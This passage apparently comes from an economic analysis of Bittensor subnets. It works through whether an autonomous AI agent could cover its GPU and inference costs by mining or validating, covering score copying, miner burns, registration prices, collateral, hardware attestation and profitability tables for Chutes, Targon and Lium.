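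Both halves of that conclusion are doubtful. The formula for miners' pay uses validators' stake, not the miner's own. Bittensor credits miners' pay as stake, so a miner that has earned a lot and not sold will hold a lot of stake. High pay therefore probably explains at least part of the correlation between miners' stake and their pay.

The study's performance measure is the chain's old "trust" score, which is the fraction of a miner's rank that remains after clipping. For the miner in the table, it would be 0.015 divided by 0.047, or 0.32. A mediocre miner that every validator scored at 0.01 would have the maximum trust score of 1. Trust measures how much validators agree, so its weak link with pay is little evidence of whether good work earns more. Bittensor has since stopped computing trust, so nobody can repeat this part of the study in the same way on current data.

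The records also end the day before subnet (alpha) tokens arrived, so they cover only the period when stake meant TAO alone. Alpha now counts toward stake weight, which could have spread influence among more people or concentrated it further on young subnets. Lui and Sun expected a material change and called for new measurements, but there seems to be no published follow-up on the same scale. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralized-AI project, so they have a commercial interest in how Bittensor compares. Their finding on concentration is still the more reliable one, because it comes from a simple count of tokens. They proposed capping each wallet's effective stake at the 88th percentile, which in their tests raised the fraction of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. Bittensor's rules as of July 2026 include no such cap.

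### Validators who copy scores

Testing miners costs money, but scores on the chain are public, so a validator can save the expense by copying other validators' scores. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes how large copiers calculated the stake-weighted median from everyone else's scores. Since dividends reward agreement with the median, these copiers earned more per token than honest validators, whose own tests sometimes led them to disagree with it.

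Copying is especially bad for new miners. A validator that copies the last consensus gives a new miner zero, because the miner's last consensus score was zero. If these copiers held more than half the stake, honest validators could never raise that score above zero. The miner would be shut out even though no validator had judged its work poor.

To counter validators who copy others' scores, Bittensor has validators submit scores in encrypted form, and the chain reveals and uses them only after a delay, by default one cycle. Copiers can then see only old scores. If miners' relative performance has changed since, those scores are wrong and the copiers' dividends fall.

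Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) simulated this remedy on about two days of real scores from 30 subnets. It added an artificial validator with 5% of the stake that always copied the latest visible consensus, and compared its dividends per token with the median validator's at delays of up to about a day. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay made the copier earn less per token than the median validator, and a delay of one cycle was enough on five of them. On the other 10, none of the tested delays did.

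Even on the 20 subnets, the copier would have gained nothing by giving up validating and staking with another validator instead. Validators took an 18% commission by default at the time, so switching would have been worthwhile only if copying returned less than 82% of the median, and it didn't on any of the 30 subnets. The simulation is more than two years old and covers a short period, but the reason for the failures still applies. Where the ranking of miners hardly changes, old scores are good enough to copy, and Bittensor concedes that no delay can help.

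The delay also makes newcomers wait longer for their first good scores. Each cycle of delay adds 72 minutes, or $2.70 of rent for the agent's GPU. A delay of 19 cycles, which two subnets in the simulation needed, would add nearly 23 hours and about $51. It would also use up some of the time when a newcomer is safe from eviction, so Opentensor advised owners to extend this immunity period by the length of the delay. An agent also can't rely on its published score to learn that its server has failed, because the score reflects work from before the delay.

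### Pay that no miner receives

Validators can also score the subnet owner's key. The chain counts the key as a miner when it calculates the shares, but withholds the key's share from the owner. This amount is the miner burn in the emission formula. According to Bittensor's *Miner Burn*, the chain destroys the withheld alpha by default, but the owner can choose to have it "recycled" so the chain can issue it again later.

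If a subnet burns 70% of miners' pay, an agent that needs 1.3% of the full amount has to earn about 4.4% of what is left. The burn also reduces the subnet's share of new TAO, which means less support for the price of the tokens the agent sells.

Large burns have been common. According to a governance proposal that Alea Research (2025) recorded in November 2025, 42 subnets burned nothing and at least 21 burned between 40% and 90%. That was before the June 2026 penalty, and the practice may have declined since, though subnets can still use it. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reported that Templar, a subnet for training models, withheld nearly all miner emissions after it finished a large training run in March 2026. NATIX announced a 100% burn on its StreetVision subnet while it redesigned the project.

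Bittensor says that a subnet gains nothing by withholding pay. NATIX evidently disagreed, arguing that alpha paid out before the subnet had a clear use would only push the price down. Its miners' income from the subnet stopped because of a change of plan, however good their work was.

Validators can use the same method to punish a subnet. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, from March 2026, describes coordinated burning as the way validators have historically enforced norms against subnets that behave maliciously or irresponsibly. This directly penalizes the miners, including any who had nothing to do with the misconduct.

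### Who writes the test, and whether it can recognize an AI

Yuma Consensus combines validators' scores, but the subnet's owner decides what those scores measure. According to Taostats' *Subnet Owner*, the owner also supplies the basic code for miners and validators. The owner decides whether speed counts for more than accuracy, how far back a miner's record counts, and whether the best miner takes all the pay. The owner may change any of these rules soon after an agent has built its business around them.

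Owners can also gain influence over the scores. Bittensor recommends that they run a validator on their own key and notes that they can stake their cut of the subnet's alpha behind it. At the full emission rate and the default 18% cut, that adds 1,296 alpha a day to their stake, or about 470,000 a year. Other validators can ignore an owner's scoring code because the chain doesn't check what they run, but they risk losing dividends if their scores drift from the consensus.

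Nothing in this process identifies the miner's operator. The chain records a key, a stake and a set of scores, while a validator has the miner's network address and the work it returns. On an inference subnet, that work is a model's output whoever runs the miner, so machine-written text doesn't reveal whether the operator is a person or a program. Attestation can prove which hardware and software are serving the requests, but it doesn't identify who or what rented the machine and collects the pay.

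An owner could write an identity check into the scoring code, but probably has little reason to. Owners and validators both receive alpha, and its price depends on cheap and reliable miners, whether people or AIs operate them. They have more reason to look for miners that cheat, and an AI that exploited a flaw in the scoring would draw attention for the exploit. Crucible Labs, which runs a validator, published a policy under which it expects an owner to investigate such a flaw and pause registration, and will probably withdraw its support if the owner does not. The policy does not specifically mention AI operators. They seem to be welcome on the network, since Bittensor's documentation includes a page on how agents can carry out operations on the chain and a migration guide written for language models.

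Validators could still cut off an agent if somebody told them which key it used. Those with more than half the stake could do it by scoring the agent zero, and on many subnets one or two organizations may hold that much. But somebody would have to persuade them to act, and the agent could pay for another slot and return under a new key that they didn't recognize.

### Validating as an income

Dividends rise with stake, so validating is a way to earn from capital. Lui and Sun found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between validators' stake and their rewards, a link that follows directly from the formula. Meeting the minimum stake weight of 1,000 with alpha costs about $2,000 at the average August alpha price and the November TAO price. On Targon it costs about $11,000. A validator that relied only on TAO staked on root would need about 5,600 TAO, worth more than $1 million.

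A validator with the minimum stake has its scores counted but earns little. Targon's validators and stakers receive 2,952 alpha a day, of which about 14% goes to people who stake TAO on root. The remaining 2,540 or so is shared across at most 3.5 million alpha held outside the trading pool, a return of at least 0.07% a day, or 26% a year without compounding. At that rate, the agent would need about $33,000 of staked alpha to cover its inference bill of $24 a day, or $40,000 if it staked with a validator that took an 18% commission.

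These calculations assume that the price of alpha holds, which is doubtful when so much new alpha is being issued. Targon creates 7,200 alpha a day for its participants, about 0.2% of the alpha outside the pool. Even after the chain's own purchases, the supply held by others grew by roughly 0.1% a day in August, faster than a staker's holding. Dilution at that pace outweighs the whole 26%, so even a staker who kept every alpha earned would own a shrinking share of the supply. The share of an agent that sold its dividends to pay for inference would shrink faster.

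An agent that ran its own validator would also have to pay for testing miners, unless it copied other validators' scores. Testing miners well would add little to its dividends, because the formula rewards stake and agreement with other validators. It could earn more by attracting other people's stake and charging a commission, but stakers can compare what each validator pays them, and a validator that copies scores may well pay more.

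## What a newcomer must pay and provide to take part

An agent has to buy a slot on a subnet before any validator will score its work. The chain sets the slot's price by formula. The subnet's owner and validators decide what hardware the agent has to supply and, sometimes, how much money it has to leave as a deposit.

### The price of a slot

By default, the registration burn rises by 26% each time somebody registers and halves every 360 blocks, or 72 minutes. Starting from P₀, the price after n registrations and t blocks is

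P = P₀ × 1.26ⁿ × 2^(−t/360)

The default floor is 0.0005 TAO and the default cap is 100 TAO, or about ten cents to $19,200 at the mid-November price of $192 per TAO. Owners can change all of these settings.

Each registration raises the registration price by 26%, and the price halves every 72 minutes, so three registrations in that time leave it almost unchanged. Ten in quick succession raise it about tenfold. With no new registrations, the price would fall from its 100 TAO cap to the floor in about 21 hours, so the same slot can cost very different amounts on consecutive days.

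With the TAO from each burn, Bittensor buys the subnet's alpha and takes it out of circulation.

Before April 2026, a newcomer could register without any TAO by solving a computational puzzle ("proof of work") instead of paying. A rework that month, described in Bittensor's *Announcements and Developments*, removed this option, along with limits on how many miners could register in a given interval. An agent with a GPU but no TAO now can't start until somebody gives it TAO or it earns money elsewhere.

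### Who loses a slot

A subnet has 256 slots by default, though its owner can cut that to as few as 64. Once all the slots are taken, each new registration evicts the lowest earner among the participants outside their immunity period. The chain compares miners and validators on the same measure, so a validator with little stake can lose its slot to a miner.

The default immunity period is 4,096 blocks, about 13.7 hours, though Bittensor says many subnets set it much longer. Immunity does not guarantee a newcomer's place, because if every participant is immune, the chain still evicts the lowest earner. At the steady rate of 60 registrations a day, a full subnet would take in 256 newcomers in a little over four days, so every slot could become immune if the owner set a longer immunity period.

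When several participants tie for the lowest earnings, the network removes the one that registered first, which helps a newcomer that is still earning nothing. If 30 older miners on the subnet also earn nothing and one newcomer registers each day, the agent could stay for about a month after its immunity ends without earning anything. On a subnet where every established miner earns something, the agent would be the next one removed.

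Slots may become less scarce. According to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*, the planned Null Consensus option has a shared capacity of 16,000 slots. Subnets will have to opt in.

### The first month as a cash flow

After registering, the miner publishes its network address. Validators find new miners when they refresh their copy of the subnet's records, which Bittensor suggests might happen every 100 blocks, or 20 minutes. They then test the miner and submit scores. On subnets that encrypt scores, the chain doesn't use them until about a cycle later. Even if validators act promptly, the first payment could easily take two or three cycles. The agent in the running example spends $3.25 an hour on its GPU and its own inference, so this wait costs it only $8 to $12.

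The wait for full pay costs far more on a subnet that scores past work. Suppose the agent pays a burn of 0.5 TAO ($96) to join a subnet that counts seven days of work, as Chutes does, and an established miner with the same hardware earns $90 a day. Assume too that pay rises in proportion to the work counted and that prices don't move. The burn and the $90 are invented.

| Time | Spent that day | Earned that day | Running total |
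|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | $96 | $0 | −$96 |
| Day 1 | $78 | $13 | −$161 |
| Day 3 | $78 | $39 | −$253 |
| Day 6 | $78 | $77 | −$294 |
| Day 7 | $78 | $90 | −$282 |
| Day 30 | $78 | $90 | −$6 |

The agent needs almost $300 in cash, about three times the burn, to get through the first week, and it doesn't recover that money until day 31. A 14% fall in the price of TAO would eliminate the $12 daily surplus and leave the agent unable to recover the money.

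The table also assumes that the agent keeps its slot. When the default immunity runs out after 13.7 hours, the agent has spent about $140, but only 8% of a full week's work counts toward its score. If the subnet is full and its weakest established miner earns half as much as the agent eventually would, the agent needs three and a half days of immunity, or about 25,000 blocks, to catch up. With a shorter immunity period, the next registration could evict the agent before its pay reflected its performance, and it would have to pay the burn again.

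In the break-even condition (the F/L term), a $96 burn adds less than a dollar a day if the miner lasts 100 days, and $169 a day if it loses its slot as soon as immunity ends.

### Deposits that only work can release

Since Bittensor's V437 upgrade in July 2026, a subnet has been able to keep part of the entry price as collateral instead of burning all of it (Bittensor, *The V437 Upgrade*, 2026). The option is off by default, but if a subnet's owner turns it on, new miners can't opt out (Taostats, *Miner collateral*).

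If the price is T and the owner sets a lock share p, the chain burns (1 − p)T and uses the rest to buy alpha, which it locks on the miner's hotkey. The lock share can't exceed 95%. After each payment cycle, the chain releases some of the locked alpha:

released = min(locked, k × alpha earned)

At k = 1, a miner gets back one alpha of collateral for each alpha it earns, on top of its normal pay. Waiting does not release any collateral. If the miner loses its slot, the remaining collateral stays locked and counts toward the price when the same key registers again. If the key never registers again, the collateral stays locked for as long as the subnet exists.

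Bittensor's *Registration collateral* gives an example with a price of 10 TAO, a lock share of 90% and k = 0.2. The newcomer pays $1,920 to register and cannot recover $192 of it. An agent that earned just enough to cover its costs of $78 a day would take about 110 days to release the rest, which it would receive as alpha, at alpha's value at the time.

By Bittensor's own formula, collateral makes the cheat in this example better off, although Bittensor uses the example to show how collateral deters cheats. The cheat uses a trading strategy that scores well for months before it collapses, and earns 80 TAO before validators stop scoring it. If the whole 10 TAO is burned, the cheat makes a profit of 70 TAO. If 9 of the 10 TAO is locked as collateral instead, the cheat's earnings release all 9 long before the collapse, and its profit is 79 TAO. Only a cheat that validators catch early loses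 part of its collateral.

Collateral deters this kind of cheating only if the total price also rises. In another of Bittensor's examples, the burned part stays at 100 TAO but the total price is about 600, so a cheat has to earn 400 TAO before detection to break even, instead of 100. Taostats likewise expects subnets that want collateral to charge a higher registration price. The price might also rise even if the owner does nothing, since honest miners who expect most of their money back can afford to pay more. An honest miner with savings loses little when the price is higher, but an honest agent with only a few hundred dollars can't pay it.

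Collateral also gives validators more power over an agent they decide to exclude. When they stop scoring its key, they also stop the release of its deposit. The upgrade added a public record of key changes, so validators can follow a miner that moves its slot to a new key. To return under an unconnected key, the agent must pay the full entry price and another deposit.

Some subnets use deposits of their own. Lium, the GPU rental subnet, describes a contract in which miners lock TAO as security and can lose it if they don't meet their obligations. The contract software is designed to let validators give more work to miners with larger deposits, so on such a subnet the size of the deposit also affects how much a miner earns after joining.

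Chutes' miner guide lists no stake or deposit among its requirements. Targon's miner settings include a minimum stake of 1,000 alpha, but it applies to validators that want to use the miner's machines.

### Machines that pass inspection

Chutes requires each server to be a whole physical machine ("bare metal") or a full virtual machine. According to its guide, miners can't use Runpod or Vast, two popular services that rent GPUs mostly as containers, which are isolated programs on a machine somebody else manages. Each server needs its own fixed internet address and about as much ordinary memory as its GPUs have video memory. A miner also needs at least one server without a GPU, with eight processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, to run the control software.

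Part of that control software chooses which applications to run on which GPUs. Chutes calls it the main thing for a miner to optimize and invites miners to rewrite it, so an agent's skill could make a difference here. The agent may also be able to run its own program on the control server, which it can't do on the locked-down GPU machines.

The rest of the guide recommends a wide range of GPUs, including cheap ones such as the T4 and A10, which understates what Chutes now requires. Agar's *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris*, a June 2026 post by a member of Chutes' engineering team, announced that every active application had moved to hardware that supports attestation. Before that month, attested machines had to use Nvidia's Hopper cards or the RTX Pro 6000, and Chutes had just added the newer B200 and B300. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission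 Mechanism Overhaul Yet* describes attestation on Chutes as a pass-or-fail condition, so a miner earns nothing extra for passing it.

Agar's *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* explains how the checks work. The miner's bare-metal server runs a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the server's operator can't read it. As the virtual machine starts, the processor measures the software being loaded and signs the measurements. Chutes releases the password for the machine's encrypted disk only if the measurements match the approved version, so a server with altered software can't finish booting. Chutes checks again when the miner adds the server to the network and each time an application starts.

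Targon goes further and supplies the whole operating system. *SN4 Mining Setup* says that the system attests to the network at every boot and that its installer erases every disk it can use, so the machine can't do much else. Targon requires an Intel processor with confidential computing enabled in the firmware, and a separate security chip. *Targon v7*, by Manifold Labs, the company behind the subnet, says that running jobs also repeat their attestation regularly, for example every 72 minutes. The installation can run unattended, so an agent wouldn't need a person at the machine, but it would need a provider that offers this hardware and allows control of the firmware.

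The minimum size is another barrier. In Targon's published example of its auctions for computing power, the minimum is eight cards, and one auction is for only 16 B200s in total, or two clusters of that size. Even eight RTX Pro 6000s, which are cheaper cards, would cost $432 a day at the $54 per card that Chutes charges. If the agent's pay took a week to rise to the level of its costs, and then rose no further, the agent would need about $1,400 to cover the shortfall.

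The inference subnet engy, by contrast, accepts consumer GPUs and checks the computation instead of the machine. Each answer comes with a fingerprint, and engy is also introducing audits that recalculate a sample of the miner's arithmetic. Lium has a reliability test and requires at least 50 megabits of bandwidth, but pays nothing extra for bandwidth above that minimum.

### Why open entry can still be expensive

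Neither these conditions nor the scoring checks who operates the miner. The only identifier an operator enters into Targon's installer is the miner's key, and Chutes describes its miners as "anonymous and permissionless". The closest thing to an identity requirement in Chutes' guide is an account with Docker Hub, a website that stores software packages, but according to the guide, a miner may not need one.

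The hardware requirements do make providers easier to trace, though. A fixed internet address usually points to a hosting company, and Manifold Labs' *Intel Whitepaper* describes giving each provider's virtual machine a fingerprint derived from its address. The hosting company may well ask for a name or a payment card, even though the subnet doesn't, so an agent that meets the subnet's requirements may still have trouble renting the server.

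Open entry can make a slot expensive. Suppose anyone with an ordinary GPU could expect to earn $1,000 more from a slot on some subnet than it costs to run. People then have a reason to register as long as the burn is below $1,000, and if more than three do so every 72 minutes, the burn keeps rising. Much of the expected profit then goes into the burn, and the newcomers who pay it also compete for the same pool of alpha.

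On a subnet with strict hardware rules, few people may be able to register, so the burn could stay low even when slots are valuable. The agent would pay little for the slot but would need an expensive server. Slots can also be cheap because demand is low. Almost any agent can afford a ten-cent slot on a subnet below the emission gate, but the alpha it earns there may not buy much GPU time.

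## What serving models earns compared with what it costs

Miners on a subnet share a fixed daily amount of alpha, so each GPU one miner adds reduces what the others earn per GPU. An agent that gets its slot cheaply still has to run its GPU for less than its share of the alpha is worth.

### Free entry and the marginal operator

Suppose a subnet pays its miners V dollars a day in total, they run N identical GPUs, and pay is proportional to work. Each GPU then earns V/N. Anyone who can run a GPU for less than that has a reason to add one, and each addition lowers the pay of all the rest. Entry stops when pay has fallen to c, the daily cost of the marginal operator, who would be the first to leave if pay fell any further. At that point

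N = V / c

and an operator whose own daily cost is c_i makes a profit of c − c_i on each GPU. If the agent's costs are the same as the marginal operator's, it only breaks even. If they are higher, it loses money every day.

Economists have studied the same problem in bitcoin mining. *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining* (Ma, Gans and Tourky, 2018) models mining as a race for a prize and concludes that free entry determines the total resources miners use, and that changing the puzzle's difficulty doesn't reduce that total. *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2021) presents a model in which free entry caps revenue per unit of computing power, because miners buy more machines whenever revenue reaches the cap. Revenue can still fall well below the cap because mining hardware has no other use.

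If a subnet's token falls or GPU rents rise, GPU owners can move their cards to other work, and pay per card should recover for those who stay. Something like this seems to have happened at Chutes. According to The Tao Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens*, Chutes could once get H200s for about $0.77 an hour through miners' pay. Then GPUs became scarce, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents. By the spring of 2026, Chutes' GPU inventory was about two-thirds smaller than in December. Chutes had also dropped unprofitable work and needed fewer cards, so higher rents explain only part of the decline.

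Even when the limit on slots keeps newcomers out, established miners can still push down pay per GPU by adding more GPUs. Chutes tells them to add GPUs to the slot they already have and never to register twice. The Chutes team described GPU rental as "a race to the bottom" in the presentation that TAO Daily recapped.

### What a GPU costs to rent

Chutes' alpha traded at $10.83 on 26 November 2026, according to DefiLlama, which tracks the finances of crypto projects. Under the default split, Chutes' miners together receive 2,952 alpha a day, worth about $32,000 at that price before any miner burn. The table shows how many GPUs that sum would rent. The rents are November medians from *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), except for the RTX Pro 6000, which is listed at the price Chutes charges its own customers.

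| GPU | Rent per hour | Rent per day | Number that $32,000 a day would rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 6000 | $2.25 | $54 | 593 |
| H100 | $3.92 | $94 | 340 |
| H200 | $4.61 | $111 | 289 |
| B200 | $7.99 | $192 | 167 |
| B300 | $9.32 | $224 | 143 |

If Chutes' miners run more cards than this, the average card earns less than its retail rent.

A careful buyer can pay less than the median. Listed prices for an H200 ranged from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour in early November. The median price of a reserved H100 was $3.26, but a reservation commits the agent to paying even if its income falls. For cards of the H100's generation, spot rentals, which the provider can interrupt, cost about 46% less than on-demand rentals. They suit work that can stop and restart, but Chutes scores miners on a week of service.

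Waiting for cheaper hardware has not worked lately either. The median price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because newer and more expensive models joined the group. Only 15% of B200 listings and 30% of H100 listings had confirmed availability.

### One rented card on Chutes

To estimate what one GPU earns, we need the number of GPUs that share the pay. Chutes doesn't seem to publish a current count, but we can make a rough guess from its business updates. In *From Volume to Value*, Agar (2026) reports that revenue per GPU rose from $4.05 to $5.89 between the start of February and mid-March, but doesn't give the period these amounts cover. If they are daily, DefiLlama's revenue figure for March implies about 2,400 GPUs.

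A daily figure of $5.89 also fits what Chutes had disclosed, which was that revenue covered 30 to 40% of its costs in February. If $5.89 was that share of a card's daily cost, the card cost $15 to $20 a day, or $0.61 to $0.82 an hour. Chutes had once paid $0.77 an hour for an H200, which is within that range.

The same method gives about 4,100 cards in early February. If the December fleet was about that size, cutting it by two-thirds would leave roughly 1,400. Each card would then earn 2.1 alpha a day, worth $22.80 at the November price, or $0.95 an hour. The fleet size is the least certain number in the example because it may have changed a good deal since the spring.

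The agent's own inference should cost far less than the earlier estimate of $24 a day, which assumed a model running all day. Suppose the agent checks its server every ten minutes, each time reading 20,000 tokens of logs and instructions and writing 1,000. *Last Week in Chutes* (Khan, 2026) lists the August price of DeepSeek V4 Flash as $0.44 per million tokens read and $1.32 per million written. At those prices, the checks would cost about $1.50 a day. With Muse Glimmer 30B, one of the cheapest models on Chutes, they would cost about eight cents a day, though a weaker model might miss faults that a stronger one would catch.

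The table below uses these figures and also assumes $3 a day for the separate control server that Chutes requires, a $96 registration burn spread over 100 days, and selling fees of 0.5%. The agent's own sales have a negligible effect on the price because the pool holds about $35 million of TAO.

| Per day | Alpha at $10.83 | Alpha at half that price |
|---|---|---|
| Miner's pay | $22.80 | $11.40 |
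| GPU rent | $54.00 | $54.00 |
| Control server | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Agent's own inference | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Registration | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Selling fees | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| **Result** | **−$36.80** | **−$48.20** |

The agent loses money at either price. It would break even only if alpha traded at about $28 or if fewer than about 530 average cards shared the rewards. Even with a 46% spot discount on the GPU, it would lose about $12 a day.

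An agent with a single card would probably earn less than this average. Chutes multiplies compute time by a factor that depends on the type of GPU, and its fleet includes H200s, B200s and B300s, which are more powerful than an RTX Pro 6000. The part of the score that rewards variety also works against small miners. Chutes raises the variety of a below-median miner to the power 2.2, so a miner running half as many applications as another gets only 22% as much for this part. Chutes' mining guide describes the scoring differently, mentioning only compute time and bounties (extra credit for being first to run an application that needs a host). Under either description, most of the pay depends on the amount of computing.

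A fall by half in the alpha price is quite possible. It dropped 35% in the 30 days before 26 November, leaving it about 90% below its June 2025 peak of $104.42. If half the cards left after such a fall, pay per card would return to $22.80. The remaining miners would have to cover their losses until then, and an agent paying retail rent would still lose $36.80 a day afterward.

### Who still makes a profit

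Someone who already owns the same card, an RTX Pro 6000, and has no other use for it would pay $1.44 a day for electricity to run it at its maximum of 600 watts (14.4 kilowatt-hours a day at ten cents each). If the card earns $22.80 a day, the owner has more than $20 left toward its purchase price and other overheads, and would still cover the electricity if the token's price fell by half. TAO Daily reports that Chutes relies on such idle hardware and gets it for "pennies on the dollar". The agent would be competing with people whose costs are far below Chutes' retail price of $54.

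An owner who can find a tenant at $54 a day will rent to them rather than mine, so idle cards are cheap only while nobody else wants them. The GPU shortage has probably made idle cards rarer. That should raise pay per card for the miners who stay, but the shortage also raises the rent an agent would pay.

Lium's *Idle pay and rented extra* describes a subnet where miners rent their GPUs to customers and receive alpha on top. An agent could try reselling GPU time there directly. The median price of an H100 on Lium was $1.79 an hour in November, according to Sarı. An agent that rented one elsewhere at the general median of $3.92 and relisted it at Lium's median would lose $2.13 an hour, or $51 a day if a customer used it all the time. It would need at least that much in alpha to break even.

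Lium also limits how much alpha it pays out. It sets a target hourly rate in dollars for each idle GPU model and caps the number of GPUs that receive the full rate. With 128 idle GPUs and a cap of 64, each gets half the target rate. Most of the alpha that idle GPUs don't claim goes to a key held by the Lium team, as miner burn. A higher token price can therefore increase the burn instead of the pay of miners who joined early. To receive this alpha, miners need a confirmed e-mail address and a connected Discord account as well as a cryptographic key. Miners with an ordinary e-mail or Google account can receive the same pay in USDT, a dollar-linked token, which removes the risk of holding alpha afterward.

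Early entrants elsewhere have had better chances. At Chutes' peak price in June 2025, 2.1 alpha was worth about $220. Operators who signed long leases before rents rose also have lower costs today, although they may now earn more by subletting the cards. An agent could look for a new subnet with few miners, but its income would depend on a young token with a thin trading pool, and a high token price would attract competing miners.

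An agent paying retail rent has its best chance of breaking even if it manages its cards better than other operators do. It could look for underpriced servers, rewrite the program that decides which applications its cards run, claim more bounties and keep its cards busy. But in the worked example, each of its cards would have to earn about 2.6 times as much as the average card to break even. That is possible only if the average card spends a lot of time idle or on poorly paid work. When Chutes consolidated its models in June 2026, Agar reported a substantial reduction in idle inventory, which leaves less to gain from better scheduling.

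Other miners can also use AI to run their servers. If an agent based on a publicly available model finds a better way to schedule work, its competitors can use the same model to improve their own scheduling, and the agent loses its advantage as everyone adopts the improvement.

An agent saves little by not needing a salary. If a human operator costs $300 a day and looks after 84 cards, the labor comes to $3.57 per card per day. The agent's own inference costs $1.50, so it saves about $2 a day on a GPU that costs $54 a day.

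### How much customers pay for

Estimates of how much Chutes depends on token buyers rather than customers vary widely. Pine Analytics' *Peeling back the layers of Bittensor's valuation* (2026) put Chutes' share of new TAO in March at 14.4%, or 518 TAO a day, worth about $52 million a year. It put outside revenue at $1.3 million to $2.4 million, which gives a subsidy of $22 to $40 for every dollar from customers.

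The $52 million is much more than miners received. Under the default split, miners would have received 41% of Chutes' 518 daily TAO, or about 212 TAO a day ($21 million a year). But miners receive alpha, so the market value of that alpha is a better measure of their pay.

Seth Bloomberg of Unsupervised Capital made this point in a reply summarized in The Tao Daily's *“The $TAO Bear Case” and the Rebuttal*. He also said that Chutes was receiving no new TAO at the time, while its miners were still being paid. That contradicts Pine Analytics' 14.4%, but Pine Analytics may have used an older figure, and the share could have changed quickly under the flow rule then in force. The Tao Daily's *Chutes Emissions Are at a Post-dTAO Low* reported that Chutes' share was at its lowest since February 2025, though it still called Chutes the highest-emission subnet.

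Bloomberg put Chutes' revenue at $5.2 million a year, extrapolating from $1.3 million in 90 days. DefiLlama's monthly figures support his estimate. They total $3.5 million for January to August 2026, or $5.3 million a year, though DefiLlama counts sponsored inference as revenue and probably relies on Chutes for the data. The Tao Daily's *From $0 to $6M, Chutes Achieves Explosive Revenue Growth* gave a higher annual rate of about $6 million in October 2025, and Own Your Mind's *Chutes* mentions a claim in April 2026 that the rate was approaching $10 million. DefiLlama's figure for that April was $495,000, or $5.9 million a year.

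Some of this revenue comes from other Bittensor subnets. According to TAO Daily, about 10% came from Affine, and several more subnets were customers. Some of their money may come from token buyers.

At the November alpha price, Chutes' miners receive about $11.7 million a year before any burn. Revenue from June to August ran at $4.6 million a year, enough to cover 39% of that amount. At the price a month earlier, about $16.60, the same revenue would have covered only 26% of what miners received. The business looks more sustainable when the token price falls, but only because miners receive less. Chutes could therefore reach its goal of covering all its costs through a lower token price, without any miner becoming better off.

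Chutes has also cut the losses it makes on customers. In February it announced changes to a free allowance of 200 requests a day (Agar, 2026, *Community Announcement*). By 20 March it had stopped serving about 10 billion free tokens a day under that program. It had also dropped a private model that cost nine times what it brought in, and a sponsored free service had ended. Some companies had been using the $20 monthly subscription for as much as $6,400 of computing per account. After these changes, revenue per million tokens was 37.7% higher than on 1 February, but the number of tokens was down 45% and total revenue about a quarter.

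Revenue per token kept rising after that. Chutes was earning about $141,000 per trillion tokens in March and a record $340,000 by 20 July, according to *Last Week in Chutes* (Agar, 2026). Despite this, its monthly revenue was lower in July than in March. If customers' payments had been miners' only income, July's revenue would have come to less than $9 a day for each of 1,400 cards.

The reported volumes differ because they cover different periods and different traffic. Chutes claimed 160 billion tokens a day, but The Tao Daily's account of Durbin's update describes that figure as a single day's traffic. Pine Analytics used a three-day average of 101 billion. Chutes' March revenue, multiplied by the 7.1 million tokens it served per dollar, gives almost exactly the same daily figure. Own Your Mind found only 6.8 billion a day, but it counted only traffic through OpenRouter, a service that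 distributes requests among providers, in about April. OpenRouter traffic had peaked at 42 billion in February, and the sponsored free service alone had accounted for about 20 billion. By July, revenue and the price per token imply a total of roughly 40 billion a day.

More traffic doesn't directly increase miners' combined pay, because the amount of alpha is fixed. It helps them only if customers' money or investors' enthusiasm raises the price of alpha. According to the October report, Chutes used revenue to buy its own token. DefiLlama records no revenue passed on to holders, but it may not count such purchases.

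Pine Analytics also calculated that, without the subsidy, Chutes would have to charge $1.41 per million tokens, compared with $0.88 at Together.ai for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The calculation treats the whole $52 million as a cost. Counting only the miners' 41% gives $0.58, which is below Together.ai's price, although Chutes also has other costs. *Bittensor and TAO* (2026) questions whether customers would stay at a higher price, since many may be experimenting because the service is cheap. The paper considers a scenario in which 30 to 60% of usage disappears with the subsidy, but nobody seems to have measured how much would.

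Customers may pay a larger share of the cost on Targon. *Bittensor and TAO* compares projected revenue of $10.4 million a year with $18 million of token emissions, but Pine Analytics notes that the revenue figure is unaudited. In March, Targon was offering H200s with confidential computing for $2 an hour, according to The Block's *DCG subsidiary Yuma highlights subnet development in 'State of Bittensor' report* (2026). If customers still paid $2, an agent renting an H200 at the November median of $4.61 an hour would need tokens to cover more than half of its rent.

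Pine Analytics expected the next halving to force Chutes to raise prices or lose miners, but only a halving of Chutes' own alpha would cut what miners receive. Chutes' alpha supply stood at 6.51 million in late November. If that is total issuance and it grows as fast as Targon's, it will reach the halving threshold of 10.5 million in the spring of 2028. Miners' daily alpha will then fall from 2,952 to 1,476, halving pay per card unless alpha's price rises or miners withdraw cards.

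### What individual miners earned

*Analytics for the Top Daily Earning Subnets and Miners in Bittensor*, by School of Crypto, is the best available source on individual earnings. It covers one day's income for up to ten top miners on each of 50 leading subnets, excluding subnets that were burning all their miners' pay. More than two-thirds of the 288 miners earned less than 1 TAO that day. All of the top ten on Chutes earned at least 10 TAO, nine miners on Lium earned 11.4 TAO each, and Targon's three highest earners received between 27 and 35 TAO.

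These were the best-paid miners on the leading subnets, so a typical miner probably earned less. But 1 TAO was worth $192 in mid-November and the agent in the example needs only about $60 a day, so some miners in the lower group could have paid for a rented card. On several subnets, including Hippius and ReadyAI, the listed miners earned less than 0.2 TAO ($38), which would not pay for an RTX Pro 6000 but might pay for cheaper equipment.

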